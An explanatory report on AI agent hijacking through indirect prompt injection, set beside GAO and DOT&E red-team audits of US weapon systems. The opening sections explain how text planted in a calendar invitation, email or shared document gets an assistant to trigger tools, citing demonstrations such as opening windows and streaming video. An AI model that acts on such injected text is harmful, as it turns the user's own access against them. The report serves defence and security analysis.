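# Hijacking Risk for Deployed AI Agents and the Lessons of Weapon System Cyber Audits

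## What it means to hijack an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act as well as answer. While a chatbot can tell its user how to reschedule a meeting, an agent can open the calendar, move the meeting and write to the attendees. Hijacking means making an agent pursue an attacker's goal instead of its user's. Attackers usually do this with prompt injection, which is text that the model takes as an instruction even though nobody with authority over the agent wrote it. In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) asked the public how to secure agents and listed hijacking first among their likely weaknesses.

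### The parts of an agent

The model at the centre of an agent only computes a likely next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text it receives, adds that token to the text, and repeats. It cannot open a calendar by itself. Ordinary software around the model, which CAISI calls "scaffolding software", passes text in and reads the output. When the output is formatted as a tool request, this software runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model. According to Security Boulevard's *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026), CAISI's request excludes customer service bots and standard tools that look up documents and answer from them, because it concerns systems that act at their own discretion.

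*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes how Google's Gemini assistants work. A main model plans a series of tasks for each request and passes them to narrower agents for Gmail, Calendar, Drive or Google Home. Each of these agents has its own tools, such as one that finds a free slot and one that sends an invitation. The assistant's short-term memory is the current conversation, and its long-term memory holds facts the user has saved and information from the user's files, emails and meetings. Permissions determine which accounts, files and devices the tools may access. A personal assistant typically works inside its user's accounts, with much of the user's access.

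### One calendar invitation from start to finish

Suppose an assistant can read its user's calendar and switch the lamps in the user's flat. A stranger sends the user a meeting invitation containing a sentence meant for the assistant, asking it to turn on the living-room lamp. The invitation appears in the calendar among the other events, but nothing happens yet.

The next morning, the user asks what is on today's calendar. The software fetches the day's events, combines them with the user's question and the developer's standing instructions, and sends them all to the model as one input. The model should output only a list of meetings, but it adds a request to the lamp tool after the list. The software confirms that the tool exists and that the assistant is allowed to use it, so it turns on the lamp.

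The fault lay in the model, which treated a stranger's sentence as the user's wish. The stranger put that sentence in the user's calendar by sending an invitation, which is a normal use of invitations, and didn't need to guess a password or break into the calendar service. The software then carried out a request that looked valid.

The lamp example is invented, but Nassi and colleagues demonstrated the same route on Gemini's web and mobile apps and on Google Assistant, using invitations, emails and shared documents. Their 14 scenarios included deleting the user's calendar events, turning on a boiler, opening the windows of an apartment and streaming video of the user through Zoom. They ran everything on their own accounts, so the work shows what was possible in early 2025 but not whether anyone was doing it to strangers.

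The researchers told Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. By late June it had added more confirmation requests before sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. Google's statement thanked the researchers but called their techniques "theoretical", although they had filmed 14 demonstrations. The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk before the fixes, and estimated that the fixes could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

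### Why text in a calendar can work as a command

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025, classifies agent hijacking as a kind of indirect prompt injection. In an indirect injection, the attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is the victim. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker, for instance a customer who talks a shop's chatbot into a discount. CAISI treats hijacking as a new form of an old security problem, in which a system does not clearly separate its trusted instructions from the outside data it handles. Current agents generally have to combine the two into a single input.

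The best-known older form is SQL injection, named after a language for querying databases. A website builds a database command around the text a visitor types into a form. If the programmer was careless, the database runs part of that text as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the visitor's text apart so that the database can never execute the text.

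Language models have no such fix, David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes its staff under partial names. A database treats commands and stored data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens before it. Developers can label outside text as data, train the model to favour their instructions, or try to detect attacks, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. In his example, a job candidate who hides a line of text in a CV can steer the verdict of a recruiter's screening tool, much as the stranger steered the lamp.

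David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with broad access that someone with less access tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix the classical cases, but he thinks there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix the problem in models. This is a judgement about how present models work, not a proof, and it applies only to the model itself. Designs that separate instructions from data outside the model can still limit what a confused model can do.

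### Permissions set the size of the damage

An attacker who hijacks an agent uses that agent's access. According to David C, the harm can be no greater than the worst that could result from giving the attacker the agent's tools directly. If the assistant in the example had no lamp tool, the same invitation could at most spoil the summary of the day. A similar sentence could cost the user money if the assistant had a payment tool.

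Nassi and colleagues graded outcomes on a scale they adapted from a security standard for cars. Turning on a boiler counts as moderate harm. Opening a window is severe because a burglar could climb in, and leaking private emails or live video of the user is critical. The same underlying weakness allows all of these outcomes. Long-term memory adds to the risk because planted text that reaches it can keep affecting the assistant after the conversation ends.

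CAISI's test tasks covered a similar range, from sending a harmless email to an unknown recipient to holding the user's files for ransom. CAISI therefore advises testers to look at the results for each task as well as the average. A hijack that rarely works may still deserve attention if it would expose a large amount of the user's data.

The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving a program or person only the access that the task needs. David C relays a simple version for agents, which says that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this rule, the assistant would lose access to the lamp switch whenever it read a stranger's invitation. This would make the assistant less useful, because much of what people want from one is reading and acting on what strangers send.

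### Control of the agent, control of a computer, a copy of the model

Hijacking gives an attacker control of the agent's actions, within the agent's permissions. It differs from two other threats to deployed agents, command injection and theft of model weights. In command injection, the attacker gains control of a computer by getting it to run their command, through the agent's tools or through faulty code around the model. In weight theft, the attacker copies the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and can then run the model without its maker's monitoring.

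Hijacking an agent can give an attacker control of a computer. CAISI gave an agent command-line access to a simulated version of its user's computer and tested whether planted text could get the agent to download and run an untrusted program. An attacker who succeeds at this can run any code on the computer and use it to begin a conventional cyberattack.

An attacker can also take over an agent's computer without the model following any planted instruction. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a case in which malware started on a machine where Anthropic's Claude was working as a coding agent. Claude detected the compromise and issued a command to stop the malicious process, but the automatic safety check that had let the process start blocked the command. A reader pointed out that the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website involved, and Willison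 agreed, calling it a "confused environment attack". Better resistance to prompt injection would not by itself have prevented the compromise. Willison instead endorsed running such agents in an isolated environment, restricting their network access and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach.

Weight theft is further removed from the agent's user. A closed model's weights sit on machines that its developer controls or rents, and an agent in someone's office only sends requests to those machines. Anyone may download an open-weight model, so there is nothing to steal. The harm falls first on the developer and then on anyone the thief uses the model against. The theft is also permanent because the developer cannot recall a stolen copy, whereas a user can usually end a hijacking by cutting off the agent's access.

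### Harm without an attacker

Agents can also go wrong without an attacker, as when the assistant deletes the wrong meeting because the model misread a request. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a policy brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, lists such misbehaviour, hijacking and model poisoning separately. In model poisoning, an attacker sabotages the model during training. The deleted meeting looks the same whatever the cause, so an investigator has to know what text the model received and who wrote it to tell hijacking from misbehaviour. This is one reason to keep the full logs of input and output that David C suggests.

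The difference also matters for testing. An agent's error rate on ordinary work doesn't measure how often it will fail under attack, because an attacker chooses the inputs and can keep looking for ones that make it fail.

### The comparison with weapon audits

There is a long public record of independent testers attacking US weapon systems that their owners trusted. Such records are rare, which makes weapons a useful comparison for AI agents. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), drew on that record and found that testers took control of weapons with fairly simple tools while the officials in charge of weapon programs believed their systems were secure. The comparison helps in judging how far an owner's confidence can substitute for an attack by someone independent. It doesn't help predict how a model will handle a calendar invitation,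 because weapons and AI agents fail for different technical reasons.

The program office that buys and manages a weapon system also plans its cybersecurity and builds it in. A separate authorising official decides whether the remaining cyber risk is acceptable and whether the system may enter service. The test organisations of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps carry out the trial attacks.

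The Pentagon's operational test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), sits above them. The statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *10 USC 139*, defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions". Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). The President appoints the director from civilian life, subject to Senate confirmation. The office approves test plans, observes the tests and analyses the data independently. It reports directly to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense, and its duties include an annual report suitable for public release.

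GAO is outside the Pentagon, and its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the agency as the "audit, evaluation, and investigative arm of Congress". For its 2018 audit, GAO read reports of cybersecurity tests from 2012 to 2017, and interviewed all the military test organisations and officials from nine program offices. It did not attack any weapons itself. GAO chose the nine offices to cover every service and several kinds of weapon, so the interviews cannot be used to estimate percentages for the whole Pentagon. It also withheld the names of the weapons, so outsiders cannot check a finding against a particular system.

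The operational test office has since lost much of its capacity. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut staff and any function the law did not require. According to GAO figures reported in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then rose to 45 by that September. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, in some cases for ordinary reasons such as completed testing or cancellation. Cyber testing fared better than most areas, with a new unit that filled its posts quickly. GAO warned of a higher risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not identify a case where this had happened.

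On 30 July 2026 the office also removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. An official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to assemble the reports into detailed profiles of US military vulnerabilities, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross replied that the reports were all unclassified and that the law requires an unclassified version. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found the files still on the site in mid-August, without links, and posted its own copies. By the end of August, Defense News reported, readers needed a Pentagon access card to open the official collection. GAO publishes its audits on its own website, so the removal does not affect them.

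## What testers did to weapon systems between 2012 and 2017

On 9 October 2018, GAO published a weapons audit that the Senate Armed Services Committee had requested. The Pentagon was then planning to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapon programs. GAO concluded that from 2012 to 2017 military testers had routinely found mission-critical vulnerabilities, which could keep a weapon from doing its job, in nearly all the systems under development. Operators mostly did not notice the testers at work.

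### How the tests and the audit worked

The military tests its weapons with red teams, groups of testers who play the attacker with the owner's permission. They attack a weapon late in its development, when the results can still affect the decision to field it. *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of DOT&E's annual report for fiscal 2014, describes a test in two phases. First, the testers and the program manager look for vulnerabilities together, and the program manager has a chance to fix them. Then a red team attacks while a military unit uses the system on a mission. The second phase tests the crew as well as the software, because alert operators may catch an intruder that the software let in.

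Red teams also decide how skilled an attacker to imitate. The Pentagon's lowest tier, "nascent", covers attackers with almost no organised capability who know only public information. "Limited" attackers can use publicly available tools against easily reached, unencrypted networks, and "moderate" ones can use customised malware and get into more isolated networks. "Advanced" attackers run long, complex operations and may know the target in detail. Attackers also differ in the access they start with. An insider has a user account and physical access to the system. A near-sider, such as a visitor touring a Navy ship, has physical access but no account, and a remote attacker has neither.

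GAO's auditors chose reports of such tests to cover every service and different kinds of weapon systems, such as aircraft, ships and communication systems. They interviewed the test organisations, the purposeful sample of nine program offices, the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and outside specialists, including the RAND Corporation and Sandia National Laboratory.

Because specific vulnerabilities are classified, the auditors did not name the weapons and kept some examples vague. They did not state how many test reports they had read, so readers cannot convert a phrase like "multiple test teams" into a rate. In The Intercept's *“An Entire Generation” of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018), Cristina Chaplain, the GAO director responsible for the audit, declined to say whether testers had found vulnerabilities in nuclear weapon systems.

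GAO also gave no count for "nearly all", but DOT&E's annual reports supply some numbers. According to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, the office reported some 400 vulnerabilities across 33 systems in fiscal 2013, about 90% of which developers could have found before operational testing. In fiscal 2014, DOT&E's specialists followed the tests of 21 systems and reported "significant" vulnerabilities on nearly every program tested that year and "critical" ones in most. In fiscal 2017 the office monitored tests of 30 programs, and DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* chapter for that year lists the F-35 fighter, the Patriot missile and a Virginia-class submarine among those that completed them. The office wrote that the tests "consistently discovered mission-critical vulnerabilities".

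These annual reports cover the same body of testing that GAO drew on, so they do not independently confirm its findings. But DOT&E oversees all of that testing, so its wording makes it unlikely that the auditors simply picked the worst cases. Some caution is warranted about the word "critical", because in 2014 DOT&E applied it to most programs rather than nearly all.

### Getting in and taking control

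In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Other teams that got into a system could often move through it and raise their privileges until they controlled part or all of it.

GAO gave examples of the control testers gained. One team took over the operators' terminals, which let it see their screens in real time and manipulate the system. It then disrupted the system and observed how the operators reacted. Another team made a message appear on users' terminals telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one downloaded 100 gigabytes.

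No published example describes a team firing or steering a weapon. The teams controlled computers, and how much physical harm that would allow depends on the weapon. The harm could be large because software now runs functions as different as targeting a missile and maintaining a pilot's oxygen supply.

The teams used tools and techniques from the nascent to moderate tiers. Some shut down parts of a system merely by scanning it, which means probing it to learn what is running there. One team had to stop its test after a scan because of safety concerns. Most attackers would begin with a scan, so a system that fails under one is fragile as well as insecure.

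Poor password management was a common problem. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapon systems contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, so the testers looked it up on the internet and gained administrator privileges for that software. Several teams also used free information or software from the internet to avoid or defeat security controls (safeguards such as firewalls and password rules).

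The weapons had security controls, but programs had often implemented them badly. One system had role-based access, which limits each user to the information and features their job requires. But its internal communications were unencrypted, so a regular user could read an administrator's username and password and use them to gain greater access. A checklist inspection could have passed the system on role-based access because the program had installed it.

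DOT&E found a similar gap in its 2014 assessments of military networks. Overall compliance with security standards exceeded 85%, yet the networks generally defended themselves poorly against dedicated red-team attacks. The office explained that a single default or weak password can give an attacker rapid access, particularly if it belongs to someone with elevated privileges. It concluded that a dedicated attacker would probably get into a network unless compliance approached 100%.

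### What the operators noticed

In some tests, the operators never detected the red team. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Another was deliberately "noisy", making no attempt to hide its activity, and still went undetected.

Operators sometimes overlooked signs of an attack because they were used to seeing them. One weapon's intrusion detection system, software that looks for unusual activity, correctly identified what the testers were doing. But its status was always "red", and the operators had become desensitised to its warnings. Another team rebooted a system to imitate a denial-of-service attack, which stops legitimate users from using a system. The operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system.

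In several tests the system's logs recorded the red team's activity, but the operators did not review them. One system had no documented procedure for reviewing its logs. Another sensor would probably have added little, because these operators already had the evidence they needed. In the cases of the red alarm and the crashing system, the security problem came from ordinary unreliability. Operators who see false alarms and crashes every day have no good way to recognise one that an attacker caused.

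According to DOT&E, defenders of US Transportation Command's network quickly detected and stopped a red team of intermediate skill during a 2014 exercise, one of the few times a command had managed to do so. They enforced strong passwords, hardened their outward-facing servers and consistently reviewed their logs with automated scripts. The exercise tested a headquarters network rather than a weapon, but many of the weapons in GAO's examples lacked the measures that worked there.

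### How operators responded

When operators didn't notice an attack, the red teams told them about it to measure how they responded. This gave the operators an advantage they would not have had against a real attacker.

Even so, GAO found that some operators were unable to respond effectively. In one test, the operators noticed the intrusion attempts and tried to block the red team, but the team easily got around their measures. In another, the red team compromised a weapon system and the operators needed outside help to restore it. GAO published fewer examples of response and recovery than of break-ins, so there is little evidence on how long a weapon would stay out of action.

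In DOT&E's 2014 network assessments, defenders were often too slow to keep an intruder from moving to another foothold or gaining higher privileges. Some rebooted systems or reloaded the software when they suspected a compromise. Doing this during an operation cuts off a service the unit needs, which may be what the attacker wanted. Reloading can also remove security patches, leaving the system more vulnerable than before.

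### Flaws that earlier tests had already found

An earlier assessment of one weapon had identified 20 vulnerabilities. When a red team tested the weapon again, the program had corrected only one of them, and the team used the same vulnerabilities to gain control of the system. Program officials told GAO that they had identified a solution, and they attributed the failure to implement it to contractor error. Another red team exploited ten vulnerabilities that previous assessments had found.

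Programs sometimes have good reasons for leaving a flaw in place. A faulty patch that would be inconvenient in an email system could be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile. Officials from one program said they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing one could take months. Some deployed weapons can only receive updates when they return to particular locations. GAO accepted that such delays can be valid, but noted that they leave some weapons operating with known vulnerabilities, possibly for long periods.

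GAO gave no overall rate of repairs, so it is unclear how typical the 1-in-20 case was. DOT&E reported in 2014 that program managers had worked to resolve vulnerabilities found in earlier years, but that new tests had revealed others. Some repairs required changes to a system's architecture, hardware or operating procedures. The two accounts are compatible, since programs could fix many old flaws and still keep failing tests.

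### Why GAO thought the tests understated the problem

GAO judged that the Pentagon probably knew about only a fraction of the total vulnerabilities, partly because testers had limited time. Most assessments lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its system because external factors cut the test short. Defense officials told GAO that a determined adversary could spend months or years on the same system.

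With so little time, red teams look for the easiest or most effective way in rather than compiling a full list of flaws. A program that fixes everything in a test report may therefore still have other vulnerabilities. DOT&E found in 2017 that teams with more time to plan and carry out their attacks often discovered more vulnerabilities and better understood how those vulnerabilities would affect a mission.

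The teams also stayed mostly within the nascent to moderate tiers and generally did not target special components such as industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment like a ship's engines and fire suppression. Counterfeit parts were outside the scope of the tests GAO reviewed. These gaps were partly due to a lack of skills. DOT&E reported that during fiscal 2017 most of the military's test agencies still could not adequately test industrial controls, data links that do not use internet protocols, or attacks through several parts of the spectrum at once. A shortage of red teams also caused a growing number of conflicts and delays in testing.

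Testers did not have access to the full real environment. One team was not allowed to attack the contractor's corporate networks that its weapon relied on. Another could not use classified networks to reach its target because of security concerns. A third team worked in a laboratory and had to simulate the weapon's external communications. GAO acknowledged practical reasons for such restrictions, but a real attacker would ignore the restrictions and might prefer to go through a contractor's network if that were easier.

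Some program officials argued that the tests were unrealistically hard because the testers received more information and access than an adversary would have. That objection could matter for an individual result, particularly one that depended on design documents, but it has little bearing on a default password that anyone could look up.

GAO's inference seems sound, although it is a judgement rather than a measurement. If a team with basic tools can take over a weapon in a day, an advanced attacker with a year could presumably do at least as well. Nobody can tell from these tests how many more flaws there were, or what share of them an attacker could use in wartime. They also provide no direct evidence about untested weapons, which GAO wrote were not necessarily more or less secure.

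### Limits of the findings

The systems in the audit were still under development. Operational tests come late in that process, but a program can still fix the vulnerabilities they uncover before the weapon reaches troops. GAO therefore warned that a vulnerability in a test report may no longer exist in the fielded system. The audit's findings describe weapons as they were when tested and are not a reliable list of ways into weapons now in service.

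GAO collected the nine-second password, the alarm that was always red and the 100 gigabytes from different test reports, so they do not describe a single weapon. It also stated that the examples do not apply to all weapon systems. The evidence for the general claim is GAO's finding about nearly all tested programs, which the examples only illustrate.

Some programs did better than others. One weapon satisfactorily kept out remote users, although insiders and near-siders could still get unauthorised access. DOT&E reported in 2016 that in recent years some programs and networks had, for the first time, effectively held off red teams imitating attackers with limited capabilities. In 2017, it reported that better patching and configuration were making networks harder for red teams to penetrate. The successful defences it had seen were in small networks, typically with at least one defender for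 every few hundred user accounts. Almost every assessment and test that year still found problems that an attacker could exploit.

A Pentagon test official told GAO that the nine-second password was weak evidence because the time needed to break a password or get into a system is a poor measure of cybersecurity. An adversary with months or years to spend, the official argued, would hardly care whether a password took a few hours or a few days to break. GAO kept the example, explaining that it showed how easily the team got in, not how secure the system was overall. The official's point is sound, and it also applies to the hour and the day that the two-person team needed. Such times help show that an attack took little effort, but increasing them from seconds to days would not make a system safe against a patient attacker.

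The Pentagon gave GAO only technical comments on the draft and cleared the report for release after a security review. The department's spokesperson told CNN that it was "continuously strengthening" its defensive posture, according to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Audricia Harris*. CyberScoop's *GAO report shows how easy it is to hack DOD weapon systems* quotes Senator Jim Inhofe, who chaired the committee that had asked for the audit, as saying it revealed a "shocking reality".

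Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of weapons buying from 2012 to 2017, disputed GAO's statement that the buying process generally neglected cybersecurity until around 2014. "What they say isn't true," he said in the Center for Public Integrity's *The military's weapons are vulnerable to hacking*, arguing that tests and requirements went back much further under the name "information assurance". The fiscal 2013 figures partly support him, since testers were already examining dozens of systems. But test officials told GAO that before about 2014, program offices had tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments by arguing that their weapons had no cybersecurity requirements to meet. Kendall's reply was about how hard the Pentagon had tried and did not address what the red teams had found.

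### A named case: the MUOS satellite network

One test from this period has a public account that names the system. It covered the Mobile User Objective System (MUOS), a Navy satellite network that carries voice and data for troops around the world. GAO did not say whether MUOS was among the systems it studied, but the test shows an individual result in more detail.

The Navy's testers examined MUOS with the program's cooperation in November 2015 and attacked it in April 2016. US Strategic Command got similar results in its own assessment. DOT&E's fiscal 2016 *MUOS* chapter reported over 1,000 vulnerabilities in the ground system, about half of them with a high potential of letting an intruder in, and judged that the network could not survive cyber attacks. The vulnerability count alone is weak evidence of how hard the system was to take over, since a thousand flaws may matter less than one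 default password, so the agreement between two separate teams is stronger evidence.

The MUOS segment that manages the network was available 6.3% of the time during the test, against a requirement of 95%, and its fault alarms were cryptic and often excessive. DOT&E advised the military to limit MUOS to small non-combat missions, testing, training and exercises until the Navy had fixed the problems and verified the repairs. Strategic Command accepted the network for early use in July 2016, consistent with DOT&E's recommendation.

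The Navy tested MUOS again in 2019, with two weeks of cooperative assessment in January and two weeks of attacks in May. That October, Davis (2019), writing for the Navy command responsible for such systems, announced in *Navy Satellite Communications System Successfully Completes Key Test and Evaluation Phase* that the network had been found "cyber survivable". DOT&E, an independent office, agreed in its *MUOS* chapter for fiscal 2019 that the network was now effective and suitable for operations, but it published no verdict on the cyber tests. It wrote that the Pentagon had neither funded nor designed MUOS to be survivable, although the system had protections that made it resilient to electronic attacks. The public record therefore contains a detailed account of the 2016 failure, but the evidence that it was repaired is mainly the Navy's own statement.

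## Weapon system audits before and after 2018

Testers have been breaking into US military computers since at least 1992, and public reports of their successes run up to 2025. Audits of weapons are rarer. GAO's 2018 report is the main one that compiled weapon test results, and GAO has since written mostly about contracts, schedules and staffing. The yearly test results come from DOT&E. Tests have repeatedly found military systems open to attack, but saying that audits repeatedly found testers taking control of weapons would overstate the record.

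### Warnings from 1991 to 2013

The 2018 audit listed earlier warnings, starting in 1991. That year the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned in *Computers at Risk* that tomorrow's terrorist might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. This was a forecast about computers in general, not a finding from weapons tests.

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network, began attacking the department's own computers in 1992 to test their security. In *Information Security* (1996), GAO reported that about 65% of some 38,000 attacks had succeeded. The organisations under attack detected only 988 of the roughly 24,700 successful attacks, and reported 267. The tests covered military computer systems in general, but the defenders missed intruders much as the weapon crews in the 2018 audit did.

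The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* in 2013. The board reported that Pentagon red teams had been very successful at defeating the department's systems with tools that anyone could download. It also judged that the United States could not be confident that its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated, well-resourced opponent, who would not be limited to such tools.

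The board, DOT&E and GAO all drew on the work of the Pentagon's own red teams, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate sets of tests would be. But the teams attacked different systems in different years, so the result is unlikely to have come from one unusually vulnerable group of weapons.

### What GAO checked after 2018

In March 2021, GAO published a second report on the subject, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*. The programs it examined had carried out or planned more cyber tests during development than past programs had. Three of the five contracts GAO reviewed contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, though five contracts are too few to give a rate for the whole department. GAO found that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps had no service-wide guidance on writing such requirements into contracts, and recommended that they develop it, as the Air Force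 had. GAO did not report a new round of test break-ins, so the 2021 findings neither confirm nor weaken those of 2018.

GAO also reviews the Pentagon's most expensive programs every year, and its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of them. It reports how many programs completed key cyber assessments before the relevant step in their schedule, and how many have a strategy for zero trust, a design that keeps checking users even after they are inside the network. These counts help show whether programs test early enough for the results to matter, but not what the testers found. GAO collected its data from program documents, interviews and a questionnaire to program offices, so some of the information is self-reported.

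Weapon programs take so long that any improvement since 2018 is hard to see. In its June 2025 assessment, GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability, and the 2026 average was slightly longer. Many weapons now reaching operational tests therefore probably began before the 2018 audit, and their designers may have settled much of the architecture by then.

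In December 2025, GAO found another reason why problems surface late. Pentagon policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapon spending largely did not call for involving testers early or testing in repeated cycles. GAO compared testing, which programs often blame for delays, to a canary in a coal mine because it mostly reveals existing problems. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had acted on none of the 13 by mid-August 2026.

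### Inside the perimeter in fiscal 2023

Congress directed DOT&E in fiscal 2003 to assess how well military missions hold up under cyber attack. The resulting Cyber Assessment Program tests working networks rather than weapons in development. It pays for red teams to attack those networks during the major exercises of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US forces in a region or for a task such as transport. Analysts then work out what the attacks would have done to the mission. These exercises can reveal failures that a test of a single weapon may miss, such as a weapon failing its users because the network it depends on went down.

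In fiscal 2023 the program assessed nine commands and four armed services. DOT&E's article on that year's work, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, describes perimeter defences as effective at most of them. Several commands had also become quicker at detecting and responding to intruders, and defenders stopped more red teams before they reached their objectives. But defences against attackers already inside the perimeter were often lacking, and red teams that got inside generally succeeded and harmed the mission. This concerned DOT&E because a persistent attacker is highly likely to get through any perimeter, given enough time.

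DOT&E put the details in a classified report for each command and service, so readers without access to those reports cannot turn "most" and "generally" into percentages or tell which commands performed badly.

Exercises and tests usually last one or two weeks, which favours the defenders. To imitate a more patient attacker, DOT&E also runs operations in which red teams stay on military networks for much longer. One in 2023 lasted about six months and involved three red teams working on many networks in several parts of the world. These teams pass the access they gain to the red teams in later exercises. Some exercise teams may therefore have started with access to a network, so their success inside it does not prove that they could have broken in during the time available.

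In fiscal 2023, relatively simple attacks carried by radio signals bypassed the network perimeter and caused critical disruptions to missions. DOT&E also could not assess the commercial clouds to which the Pentagon was moving classified data, because the companies gave it only limited access to their infrastructure. A good result at the perimeter of a command's own network is therefore weak evidence that its radio links or its data in commercial clouds are secure.

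Testing the same command again seemed to help. DOT&E reported that commands almost always did better in later assessments, and credited the recommendations that come with each one. But DOT&E was judging its own program, and commands that practise for a known kind of test may improve at the test more than at defence in general. Still, some of the best-defended parts of the networks had gone through several rounds of assessment and repair.

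### What the red teams found in fiscal 2025

The cyber program supported 72 events in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that red teams were finding it harder to get into networks and keep their access, but also that the teams need better resources. The added difficulty could therefore reflect stronger defences or red teams that were short of people and tools. The published account does not distinguish between these explanations.

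Some parts of the military show better signs of progress. Navy ships reported more cyber incidents when red teams attacked them during training before deployment. DOT&E counted this as an improvement because crews were reporting attacks they might previously have missed or kept to themselves. It credited a specialist defence team on board and a set of responses the team had handed out in advance. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, also showed measurable improvement in its cyber defence during the Global Thunder 2025 exercise, particularly in combining data from sensors on several networks.

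Crews in GAO's 2018 audit often failed to notice an attack, while more of the problems described in the 2025 article arose after an attack was noticed. DOT&E found gaps in how organisations reported incidents, coordinated and responded. Ships had problems reporting and classifying incidents, and the services did not always share intelligence about cyber threats within the same region. Some weaknesses have lasted for years. According to Defense Daily, DOT&E's fiscal 2017 assessment found that the Pentagon's Cyber Protection Teams, which defend military networks, fell short of expectations. Exercises in fiscal 2025 still revealed gaps in the process for deploying them.

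Attackers can also reach computer networks by first getting into a building. The program ran nine physical security assessments in fiscal 2025 and found weaknesses at multiple facilities that would have let an intruder do this. DOT&E then worked with the buildings' owners on ways to reduce the risk.

The military's growing reliance on shared cloud services is another concern. Sharing data this way is efficient, but it concentrates risk by making many missions depend on the same infrastructure. DOT&E observed that connections between systems and networks magnify the risk from a local weakness, so a flaw that would once have affected one unit may now affect several.

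The program sometimes found flaws early. It wrote six reports on the Joint Fires Network, a system that connects commanders and weapons across the services, and the developers could start repairs while still building it. The Air Force also asked DOT&E to assess the risks of a new computing service before extending it from the first few bases to the whole department. The commander responsible used the results in deciding to approve the expansion. In these cases, the owners asked for attacks on their systems before relying on them more heavily. GAO's test officials said program offices had tried to avoid such attacks before 2014.

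The exercises remain milder than a war would be. Commands still hesitated to allow simulated attacks that might disrupt their training, and mostly accepted controlled, low-impact ones. This is reasonable, since a red team that shuts down an exercise stops everyone else from training. But it means nobody has seen how a command would cope with the full range of damage a capable attacker might attempt.

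### Six survivable systems out of twelve

DOT&E also publishes yearly totals for the weapons and other systems it evaluates. It judges whether a system is effective (it can carry out its mission), suitable (troops can keep it working and use it safely), and survivable against the threats it is likely to meet. The fiscal 2025 report compares that year with the previous nine.

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
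|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

In 2025, DOT&E judged four systems not survivable and two only partially survivable. It attributed these results primarily to cyber vulnerabilities.

The rise from 30% to 50% may be due to chance, because the 2025 group had only 12 systems. If each system had a 30% chance of being survivable, as in the earlier years, a group of 12 would contain six or more survivable systems about one time in eight. If two of the 2025 verdicts had gone the other way, the share would have been 33% or 67%. The shares for effectiveness and suitability fell in 2025, but they also come from too few systems to establish a decline.

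The groups also contain different systems, because DOT&E evaluates whichever ones reach the right stage of testing that year. A year with many simple systems can look better than one with many complicated ones, even if nobody has improved at security. DOT&E also removed many programs from its oversight list in 2025, and nobody has published an analysis of whether they were more or less secure than the ones that stayed.

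DOT&E published 28 evaluations in fiscal 2025 but judged survivability in only 12. In ten reports it lacked the data for at least one of its three judgements, and in eight it had not planned to make all three, because an earlier report had covered the omitted judgement or it was out of scope. If the systems without enough data also had the least security testing, the published share could be too favourable.

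The nine-year average also doesn't show how the share changed within that period. The share may already have been close to 50% by 2024, or it may have fluctuated from year to year. Judging a trend would require each year's result and some account of how the systems and the simulated attackers changed, since an attack that counted as advanced in 2016 may be routine now.

A "survivable" rating covers missiles and other physical attacks, electronic jamming, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as well as cyber attacks. Among threats other than physical attack, testers try cyber attacks most often. This may partly explain why cyber weaknesses account for most of the failures, since testers can only find the kinds of weakness they look for.

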